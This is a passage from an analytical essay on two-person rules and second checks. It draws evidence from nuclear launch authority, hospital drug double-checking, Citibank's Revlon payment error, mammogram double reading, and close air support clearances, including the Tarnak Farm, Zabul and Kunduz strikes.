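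Rep. Scott Peters's office replies in *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"* that the Constitution does not define the commander-in-chief's powers precisely and so leaves room for Congress to act. The courts would probably have to settle whether it does.

The objection about speed is strongest for retaliation. A Russian missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the continental United States, and the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. A president who raises the idea of a first strike himself usually has no such deadline. But telling the two situations apart is difficult, and officials could lose time arguing over whether an attack had begun.

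The claim that requiring a second person's consent would weaken deterrence has less support. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states that decide collectively as less credible. They still oppose giving Congress part of the president's authority. They would rather require the president to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when time allows, without giving any of them a veto.

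Some reformers propose a delay rather than a second person. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert so that a president could not launch them within minutes on a false warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart, and that in a crisis each side would race to put its missiles back on alert. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, describes a proposal in which the president would decide on retaliation during an attack but order the military to wait until a set hour before carrying it out, leaving time to discover a false alarm. She thinks the military is unlikely to support it because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

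Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons while they exist, though she presents this as a reason to eliminate them. Her case against requiring a second official is persuasive when an attack is already on its way, but weaker for a first strike in peacetime, when an hour's delay would rarely endanger the country.

### Other countries and the submarine B-59

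Lewis and Tertrais report that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to require two people at some point in the release process. Some require two physical actions or two parts of a code. Others place a verifying official beside the person who gives the order, or send separate orders to the units that hold the missiles and those that hold the warheads.

Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel tend to expect their leaders to decide collectively on nuclear use, even where the prime minister has the legal authority to decide alone. France and Russia are closer to the American model. China's system was thought to be more collective, but Lewis and Tertrais doubted in 2019 whether that was still true under Xi Jinping. Much of this information comes from the governments' own accounts.

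The most famous case in which another officer's opinion apparently made a difference occurred on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarine, B-59, to surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, calmed down and surfaced.

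Orlov described a consultation rather than a vote, although popular versions say that all three officers had to consent and that Arkhipov alone refused. Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired close to it, which the captain could have taken for an attack. Soviet submariners' accounts also differ on the rules for using the torpedo and on how close Savitsky came to firing it.

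If Orlov is right, Arkhipov questioned whether to fire at all, which is not part of the second officer's role in an American missile crew, and he was senior enough for the captain to listen. The episode is evidence for having such a person present, but it can't show that a formal rule requiring consent would reliably produce the same result.

### Which conditions conventional targeting lacks

The nuclear rule works under conditions that a targeting headquarters or a ship's crew can only partly reproduce.

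| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Conventional targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | A crew may never receive a real launch order | A headquarters may review 100 nominations a day |
| Slow tempo | Maintenance can wait for a second qualified person | A ship's crew may have 45 seconds |
| Screened staff | Each person passes reliability checks and trains for the task | The second person may be whoever is on shift |
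| Physical enforcement | Separated keys, and codes that nobody holds alone | The second approval may be a click or a spoken "yes" |
| A clear answer | The codes match or they don't | No code can show that a building holds shells |

The lack of a clear answer is the hardest difference to remove. Even when a launch under attack has to be quick, two officers can carry out their check because comparing codes takes very little time. But two analysts looking at a blurred roof have to make a judgment, and the second may know no more than the first.

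Because the rule is rarely used, it is less prone to the habituation that affects daily approvals, although crews still repeat their drills. There is also little evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. The United States has never had an unauthorised nuclear launch, but locks, codes and screening may have contributed as much to that record as the second person, and the system has had lapses in custody and in the handling of codes.

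Conventional forces can still use the model to guard against unauthorised acts, such as changes to a target list. The Israeli officer who said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative could not have done so if each addition had needed a second authorised person's approval.

Physical enforcement of a two-person rule is easy to add at a desk, where the system can require two separate logins. It is impossible in a single-seat fighter unless the second person is elsewhere and the communications link works. At a headquarters, staff time is the larger problem. A full second review would double the 17 hours a day needed to review 100 nominations for ten minutes each. A second person who only confirmed that the first was entitled to approve the strike could finish in seconds, but would not catch a mistake about what the target building contained.

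## Whether a second check catches errors

Most published research on whether a second person catches mistakes comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it.

The second nurse's check can be independent or primed. In an independent check, she works out the answer without seeing or hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse has already shared something that may sway her, such as the name of the drug or the dose.

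### Required and voluntary checks in a Sydney hospital

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring most double checks. She relies largely on her 2020 study with colleagues, in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. The study's error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing.

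| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that a second nurse fully checked | 3,332 | 416 |
| Independent checks among these | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less common with a second check, after adjustment for factors such as the nurse's experience. Where the hospital required the check, the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm. The comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or left incomplete only 231 of the required checks. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks. Hospital policy required them, but nurses made an independent check on only 1.0% of these doses and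 a primed one on 92.5%.

Errors were less common when nurses chose to have a colleague check their work, but the checks may not have been the reason. Nurses asked for these checks more often when they weren't doing two things at once, and those who asked may also have been more careful in ways that observers couldn't record. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, but they couldn't adjust for how careful each nurse was.

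Selection could also have hidden part of the benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more voluntary checks, and if they asked mainly about doses they found difficult, the checked doses would have had more errors to begin with. A check may also work better when someone has a particular doubt to settle. That would be a reason to let analysts ask for a second opinion whenever they want one, although they won't ask when they are wrong but confident.

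Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding her. At that rate, a second check of 200 nominations would take just over 21 hours.

Other hospital studies are inconclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of these three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 drugs given with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. If the checks caused that difference and took as long as they did in Sydney, preventing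 each error would have taken about 120 hours of a second nurse's time.

Some hospitals have started to drop the requirement for double checks. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped it for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. In Britain, Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) sets out a feasibility study on removing unnecessary checks. The American result supports dropping checks that staff do as a routine, but it doesn't show that a properly independent check would be useless.

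### Why nurses skip the check or share the answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip second checks and what might change that in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. The usual reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, having no colleague free and believing that the drug posed little risk. Nurses also checked less often when they knew the drug or the patient well. In one Australian hospital, newly qualified nurses double-checked certain drugs 97% of the time in the medicine room, where colleagues were at hand, but 80% of the time at the bedside.

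Nurses at a British children's hospital were least likely to do the part of the check that needed the most independent thought. They completed 11 of the 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but worked out the dose independently only 30% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer at a targeting headquarters might compare the coordinates on two forms without asking whether the building is an ammunition store.

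Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that log each check have raised compliance in some hospitals, but the evaluations are few and inconsistent. Many studies count a second signature as compliance, regardless of what the second nurse did before signing.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors a check misses by planting errors. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 told to use a single check. The second nurse seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. In some cases, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured her.

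In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025), 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepared an opioid for a dummy patient. Each of four planted errors was caught by between 55% and 63% of the pairs. Four in ten pairs missed that the name on the wristband didn't match the medical record. The hospital required an independent double check for opioids, but half of the pairs completed at most one of its seven elements. Nobody did the exercise alone, so it can't show how much the second person added.

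A second check can miss an error even when it covers the right item. In the simulated emergencies described in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and accepted it.

Westbrook's team then enforced independence in a 2026 trial, in which 82 nurses gave simulated drugs both under single checking and in pairs whose members had to check separately. The pairs caught 77.7% of the planted errors, against 66.3% with a single check. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among less experienced nurses, the rate was 73.0% with a single check and 67.0% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses did 26% better as single checkers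 than as the first checker in a pair, which suggests that they relaxed when they knew a colleague would check after them.

Independent checking also helped outside medicine. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. They were more accurate when they checked independently than together. They were also better at matching one item against another than at tasks that required analysis, and deciding what a building contains requires analysis.

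### How often two reviewers miss the same error

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether they catch the errors that the first one misses. Let *m* be the share of wrong nominations that each reviewer misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same nominations.

If the first reviewer has missed an error, the chance that the second misses it too is *m* + *r*(1 − *m*). Multiplying this by *m* gives the share that both miss:

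*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.4, 16% of wrong nominations get past both reviewers when *r* is 0, and 28% do when *r* is 0.5. The table applies this to the earlier example of 200 nominations, 20 of them wrong. It assumes that either reviewer can block a strike, that each wrongly rejects 5% of valid nominations, and that these rejections have the same correlation as the misses.

| | Wrong nominations that get through | Valid nominations rejected |
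|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 0 | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 0.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Two reviewers, *r* = 1 | 8 | 9 |

If the two reviewers' misses are uncorrelated, the second stops 4.8 more wrongful strikes and loses about 8.6 more valid engagements. A correlation of 0.5 halves both figures. In either case, adding him is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a lost engagement, before counting the time he takes. He takes just as long when the correlation is 0.5, but provides half the protection. The force could keep some of the valid engagements by investigating disagreements instead of treating every objection as final.

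A correlation of 0.5 between two checkers' misses is realistic. In Westbrook's trial, single checks missed 33.7% of the planted errors. Pairs would have missed about 11% if their misses had been uncorrelated, but they missed 22%. The formula gives that rate when *r* is about 0.5. Part of the gap probably came from nurses trying less hard in pairs, and the formula can't separate that effect from a tendency to overlook the same things.

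### Citibank's three approvals

Two years before its London trader entered the wrong order, Citigroup made a larger mistake that three people had approved. On 11 August 2020, its subsidiary Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics firm Revlon, but sent them about $900 million because the payment also included the loan's principal.

According to a 2021 ruling by the federal trial court in New York, one person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to change three fields in the software, but they changed only one, which all three believed was enough. They saw a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and they expected the interest to leave anyway. About $500 million was still in dispute when an appeals court ruled for the bank in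 2022.

If three reviewers each missed 40% of errors and their misses were uncorrelated, only 6.4% of errors would get past all three. But the Citibank reviewers shared one false belief about the software, so the second and third approvals gave no protection against this error. Someone who didn't know the software but compared the outgoing total with the interest due would probably have caught it.

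### When sharing the job reduces effort

People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who thought that only the team's result would count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Pairs whose members expected individual feedback kept up their effort and found more failures than a person working alone.

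The same loss of effort would remove much of the benefit in the targeting example. If each reviewer catches 45% of the errors instead of 60%, about 6 of the 20 wrong nominations get through when their misses are uncorrelated. About 8.5 get through when the correlation is 0.5, slightly more than the 8 that get past a single reviewer who knows that nobody will check after him.

A second person does not necessarily prevent automation bias either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone in an aviation task. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem the automation failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first.

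An operator who approves a machine's nomination is a second checker. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others searched boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot's marks showed every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, then left out five. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

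Both groups spent about the same time searching and covered about the same area. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. The experiment was small, but it suggests that audit logs can't prove a review was careful. A log can reveal that an analyst hurried, but an analyst who kept a picture open for two minutes may still have missed what was in it.

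Hiding the first checker's answer from the second should help, though the evidence is mixed. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search imitation X-rays for a rare letter. In the first experiment, the second searchers couldn't see the first searchers' marks, and they tried as hard as people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while individuals found 40%.

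In the second experiment, the researchers showed second searchers marks that they had prepared themselves but presented as a partner's. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers. But when the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the test, second searchers found about as many targets as people working alone, so seeing the marks had done little damage to their searching. Pairs found 67% of the targets in that quarter.

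Two things limit how far this result applies to targeting. First, in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people had several tasks at once, and the second checkers did reduce their effort after seeing a reliable partner's results. That is closer to the situation of a duty officer watching several screens. Second, the imaginary partner in the 2024 experiment never marked anything wrongly. A wrong nomination is a false mark, so the experiment can't show how readily a second reviewer would accept one.

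### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening offers some of the best conditions for independent review. Many programmes have two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, and only about 3 to 5 in 1,000 show cancer. According to Cymek's summary of the older research, some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one. Others found no difference, or enough extra false alarms to outweigh the gain. In a Dutch comparison, second readers who couldn't see the first reader's conclusion found marginally more cancers than those who could, but also raised slightly more false alarms.

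Recent trials have added software to the process. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5%, compared with 1.4% without it. A follow-up in *The Lancet* (2026) reported 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

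The Swedish radiologists could see the software's scores and marks, so theirs was a primed check by the usual definition. The check probably worked because the software added information that a second radiologist with the same training might not add, and sent the riskiest images to two people.

In a German study of about 463,000 women, published in *Nature Medicine* (2025), radiologists did not see the software's rating at first in some cases. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a prompt told the radiologist to look again. These prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. However, they chose when to use the software, so selection may account for some of the difference, as it may for the Sydney nurses' voluntary checks.

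Radiologists learn of many of their errors through biopsies and cancers found later, which helps them improve and gives software makers reliable examples. Targeting staff often lack this feedback.

### Designing the second check

The second reviewer should start from a source that the first did not use. For example, one analyst could work from a picture of a building and the other from reports about who uses it. The sources also have to come from separate origins, since two reports that repeat the same informant count as one source.

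The system should also hide the first reviewer's answer and the machine's from the second reviewer until he has recorded his own. This is easier at a headquarters, where analysts can work at separate screens, than on a hospital ward, where two nurses check the same syringe together. If the analysts work at the same time, the check adds delay only when the second takes longer than the first. Separate records also let supervisors give each reviewer individual feedback, which kept people working hard in the 2018 experiments.

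Asking each reviewer a different question can catch errors that both would miss if they did the same check. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong nominations come from misreading a picture and 10 from old intelligence, and each reviewer catches 60% of the errors they check for, with no correlation between their misses. If both study the picture, they catch 8.4 of the first group and none of the second. If one studies the picture and the other checks the age of the intelligence, each catches 6, for a total of 12. But if all 20 errors were in the picture, splitting the questions would catch 12, while having both study it would catch 16.8. A force therefore needs to know where its errors come from before it divides the work.

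None of this helps if the second reviewer can't say no. Zhao and colleagues found that junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones, and a young analyst may find it harder still to contradict a colonel. The reviewer should not report to the person whose nomination he is checking, and his refusal should stop the release until someone outside the pair has examined the reason. The officer on USS Vincennes who called out "possible COMAIR" was right, but his warning didn't oblige anyone to hold fire. A captain with 45 seconds to stop a missile would need the power to overrule such an objection, but when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the refusal can stand until someone produces better evidence.

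## Clearance by a controller in close air support

Two reviewers catch more errors when they work from different sources. In close air support their sources usually differ, because one reviewer is in the air and the other is on the ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) defines the mission as air attacks on hostile targets so close to friendly forces that each attack must be coordinated with those forces' fire and movement.

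Except in self-defence, aircrew may not drop a bomb near friendly troops until a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) clears them to do so. From several kilometres up, the crew may be unable to tell friendly soldiers from enemy ones. The JTAC is normally with the ground unit and should know where its soldiers are, but can't drop a bomb himself.

The second person, the controller, must be qualified. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) sets the requirements for joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) programmes and notes that this term has replaced "forward air controller". The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training and certification.

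### An attack from check-in to release

The crew check in by radio and report their position, their weapons and how long they can stay. The JTAC describes the situation, including where friendly troops are, then gives a game plan that states the type of control and the method of attack. In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew must find the target with their eyes or sensors. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, they send the weapon to a position the JTAC has supplied and need not see the target.

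The JTAC then gives the nine-line brief, always in the same order. Lines 1 to 3 give the starting point of the attack run, the heading and the distance. Line 4 is the target's elevation, line 5 its description and line 6 its location. Line 7 is how the JTAC will mark the target, line 8 is where the nearest friendly troops are, and line 9 is which way the aircraft should leave. The JTAC adds any restrictions, such as an attack heading chosen so that a bomb that falls long or short will not land on friendly troops.

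The crew then read back the critical items, traditionally the elevation, the location and the restrictions. For a bomb-on-coordinate attack, they should read the figures from the aircraft's system after entering them, so that the readback also checks for typing errors. This matters because, in a military grid reference, one wrong digit in the third place of a five-digit easting moves the aim point by 100 to 900 metres.

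A correct readback shows that both parties have the same numbers, and correlation tests whether they mean the same object. The JTAC typically talks the crew from a large landmark to a small one, for example from a river bend to a road and then to the third building along it. The controller learns more by asking what the crew can see than by asking whether they can see a white building, since there may be several.

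As the aircraft turns to attack, the crew call "in", usually with their heading. The JTAC replies "cleared hot" if the crew may release on that pass. "Continue" lets them keep flying the attack but not release, and "abort" ends it. The crew must hear the clearance before they release, so this is a consent step, and the abort call adds a veto. The 2014 edition also added guidance on aborting after launch, when a crew may still be able to steer a guided weapon away.

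### What each type of control requires

US doctrine has three types of control, which differ in what the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) must see and how many attacks one clearance covers. A 2019 edition replaced the 2014 text, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* still listed that edition as current in March 2025.

| | When the JTAC uses it | What one clearance covers | Clearance call |
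|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | He needs to control each attack, and the situation requires him to see both the attacking aircraft and the target | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 2 | He needs to control each attack, but can't see the aircraft at weapon release or can't see the target | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 3 | He needs to clear several attacks within one engagement, under stated restrictions | Every attack that meets the restrictions | "Cleared to engage" |

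Under Type 1 control, the JTAC can see that the aircraft is pointing at his own platoon. Under Type 2, he may depend on an observer, a drone or the attacking crew for information about the target. If he depends on the crew, he is checking their judgment using information they gave him.

Type 3 control doesn't require the JTAC to see the aircraft or the target. The JTAC sets limits, such as the kind of target, area, time or heading, and the flight leader decides when to attack within them. The JTAC listens to the radio and can still abort. This is a small-scale version of approving a class of targets in advance, and it goes out of date in the same way. If an aircraft makes six attacks three minutes apart, the clearance is 15 minutes old by the last one. Soldiers walking at 3 km an hour could have moved 750 metres by then.

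American forces relied heavily on Type 3 control in Iraq in 2003. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* describes controllers clearing aircraft to drop weapons within a given area for a set period. During major combat, aircraft struck 15,592 aim points on missions that combined close air support with attacks on enemy forces in designated zones. These strikes made up 79% of the air attack effort. Controllers would have had difficulty verbally guiding each crew to each target.

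Brady (2020), an Air Force major, argues that forces apply the full procedure too widely. He says the procedure exists to reduce the risk of killing friendly troops, while the mission is to affect the enemy, and only some attacks in support of ground troops carry enough of that risk to need the usual level of control. He expects this confusion to cause serious trouble in a war against an equal opponent. His argument is a good one for using a lighter type of control when the nearest friendly soldier is far away and everyone knows it. But in all three cases below, people believed something false about the place they were attacking, so they would probably also have misjudged how much control the attack needed.

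### The ground commander and the pilot

The supported commander sets the priority, effects and timing of the attacks. The JTAC clears releases on that commander's behalf and does not choose targets independently. If the weapon will land so close that it may hurt friendly troops ("danger close"), the commander must personally accept the risk, and the JTAC passes the commander's initials to the crew.

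Clearance allows the crew to release a weapon but does not require them to. They remain responsible for following the rules of engagement and hitting the target they were cleared to hit, and they can refuse if something looks wrong. Three people or groups can therefore stop an attack, and each can rely on the other two.

### Tarnak Farm, 2002

On the night of 17–18 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp near Kandahar. The pilots of two American F-16s passing overhead after a long patrol saw the firing. No JTAC was involved, because nobody had asked for an air attack. The pilots answered to a controller aboard an AWACS, an airborne radar and command aircraft.

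The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Visual Timeline Chart* sets out the radio calls. The wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, asked permission to fire his cannon and was told "standby". His flight leader added, "Let's make sure that it's not friendlies". An order to hold fire and a request for details of the firing came about a minute later. Within seconds, Schmidt reported men on a road and what looked like artillery shooting at him, and said he was rolling in to attack "in self defence". His 500-pound bomb hit about a minute after the hold-fire call, killing four soldiers and injuring eight. A call to disengage because of friendly troops at Kandahar came after the impact.

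The pilots could see flashes but not who was making them, and the AWACS crew could not see the ground. According to the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings*, neither crew knew the range existed. Other people knew about it, and the Canadians had coordinated the exercise properly and placed a sentry in the control tower at Kandahar airfield.

The board found that Schmidt failed to mark the target properly and so had no position to report, which made it harder for the AWACS crew and the air operations centre to match the firing with the exercise. But DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* reports that Michael DeLong, then deputy head of US Central Command, said Schmidt, the wingman, had supplied the requested information before he attacked.

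Schmidt believed that someone was shooting at him, but his leader had doubts and the controller was still asking questions, so the two parties did not share a false picture. The check was working, slowly, until the right of self-defence let Schmidt go ahead before it was complete.

The main dispute is whether Schmidt needed that right. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Final Report* concluded that the soldiers' weapons posed no threat to the jets at the height they had been flying. In the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004), Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson says Schmidt should have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance, and calls the self-defence claim a pretext. Schmidt's lawyer told The Washington Times (2004) that the AWACS crew never gave a direct order not to fire and that Schmidt had made an honest mistake. Three combat pilots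 who reviewed the case said Schmidt had acted reasonably.

Even if Schmidt sincerely felt threatened, he would have lost very little by leaving. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 km in a minute. According to the timeline, the last round from the ground was fired just over a minute before the bomb hit, so a pilot who had kept watching would have seen the firing stop. A self-defence exception could therefore let a pilot evade at once but bomb without clearance only when he can't get away.

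### Zabul, 2014

The strike in Zabul province, Afghanistan, on 9 June 2014 followed the close air support procedure much more closely, but it killed six friendly soldiers. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs the strike from the radio traffic.

American and Afghan troops were waiting for helicopters at dusk, with a B-1B bomber circling five miles out. At 7.49 p.m. one group reported fire from about 450 metres to its west. The JTAC and the ground commander were at another position more than a kilometre away. Some of the soldiers under fire climbed to a ridgeline to shoot back. Part of the command group learned of the move, but not everyone who needed to know was told.

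At 7.54 the JTAC gave the crew a suspected enemy position 500 metres from the troops, on a bearing of 230 degrees. The crew saw muzzle flashes and, after correcting themselves, placed them 150 metres away on a bearing of 300 degrees. The JTAC asked whether they could see any infrared strobes, the flashing markers that friendly soldiers wore. They answered, "Negative IR strobes." The JTAC had told them that positions without strobes were enemy ones, according to Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014).

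The bomber's targeting pod could not detect infrared strobes. Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan friendly fire incident* reports that the ground commander, the JTAC and the crew all believed it could, and that the crew had assured the JTAC they would be able to identify the markers. The crew also looked through night-vision goggles, which could have detected the strobes, but the aircraft was too high for the goggles to work (The Washington Times, 2015).

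Suppose the JTAC thinks the ridgeline is equally likely to hold friends or enemies, and believes the pod would miss a friendly strobe only one time in 20. Given those beliefs, hearing "negative" should raise his estimate that the people there are enemies from 50% to about 95%. But the crew would have reported "negative" whoever was there, so the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

Everyone in the chain wrongly believed that a strobe would be visible through the pod. Under the formula for two reviewers who miss the same error, the second party added nothing, because the JTAC's question and the crew's answer both relied on that belief. If anyone had asked to see a strobe through the pod during planning, the test would have exposed the mistake without harming anyone.

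Other warnings in the conversation did not depend on the pod. The flashes on the ridge were roughly 470 metres from the enemy position that the JTAC had just given. Then, at 8.01, his nine-line put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target, although their reported position was about 150 metres southeast of it, a difference of more than 400 metres. A readback of line 8 would have repeated the wrong position, so someone had to compare it with the earlier report to catch the error.

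There was time for a radio call asking every man in the group under fire to give his position. The crew took four passes and about 21 minutes to release the two bombs, and the call would have fitted between any two passes. (The report's summary gives the time of impact as 9.21 p.m., which looks like a slip for about 8.22.) The group had already been shooting back for half an hour by the time the bombs fell, though commanders could reasonably worry about leaving troops under fire for longer.

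The JTAC had joined the team only two or three days before, and the force had not held a full rehearsal. Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, who led the investigation, concluded that the key people had "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals", as Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him. Later television coverage asked whether the pod was to blame, and *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) gives the airmen's reply. The two explanations are compatible, because the pod's limits made the strobe check useless and confusion over positions meant that no other check could catch the error.

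### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016), the charity's American branch. The person who cleared the attack could not see the building, and those who could see it did not know it was a hospital.

Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a Taliban-held building, and an American special forces team with a JTAC supported the request. The hospital was on the US no-strike list. But *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and that its crew had not prepared properly. Early in the flight, a missile was fired at the aircraft.

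The intended building was about 400 metres from the hospital, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016). General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said in November 2015 that the coordinates given to the crew led their sensors to an open field, so they looked for a large building nearby that fitted the spoken description and mistook the hospital for the target.

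*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) reports that the crew circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked the ground team to confirm the target. The building was out of the JTAC's line of sight. When he confirmed the target, he meant the building he had in mind, but the crew took him to mean the one on their screens. The aircraft's commander finally gave way, and the gunship fired for 30 minutes and nine seconds.

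The crew and the JTAC thought they were discussing the same building, but each meant a different one, and confirming the same description again could not reveal this. If the crew had measured the coordinates of the building under their sensor and read them to the JTAC, he would have seen that it was 400 metres from his own target. Campbell said the crew did pass the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing, but staff there, who had the no-strike list, failed to make the connection.

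A clearance for a gunship also covers a great deal of fire. MSF's Belgian president, Meinie Nicolai, said it was "incomprehensible" that nobody called off the attack (quoted in *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike*). If the clearance had lapsed every two minutes, the crew would have had to ask for renewal about 15 times. That would have helped only if each renewal required new information, such as whether anyone was shooting back. The Intercept reports that investigators found that no gunfire came from the hospital.

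Red River Radio's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime* (2016) quotes the official causes as "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures". For a designer, the crew's doubts are the most useful part of the record. Crew members who could see the building clearly suspected that it was the wrong one, but under the procedure they had to seek reassurance from someone who couldn't see it.

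### Digital messages and machine suggestions

A JTAC can now send the nine-line as a data message that loads into the crew's system, and the JTAC and crew can share a map or the aircraft's video. The Joint Chiefs' 2014 edition already covered this "digitally aided" support, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations* shows that the service added its own description of the capabilities. As far as public documents show, these tools had not replaced the JTAC's clearance by late 2026.

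Data messages are meant to prevent copying errors, the kind a readback catches best. In a hypothetical example, 4 of 200 nine-lines contain a misheard or mistyped figure and another 6 describe the wrong object. Reading the figures back catches 3 of the 4 and none of the 6. If data messages remove all the copying errors, the readback will seem to catch nothing, and crews may want to drop it. The 6 worse errors will remain, now in neatly formatted messages.

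The readback still confirms that the right aircraft has the message, that the weapon holds the figures the JTAC sent and that the crew have noticed the restrictions. Saying the numbers aloud also gives a listener who knows the ground a chance to object. When a link fails, the readback is again the main defence against copying errors.

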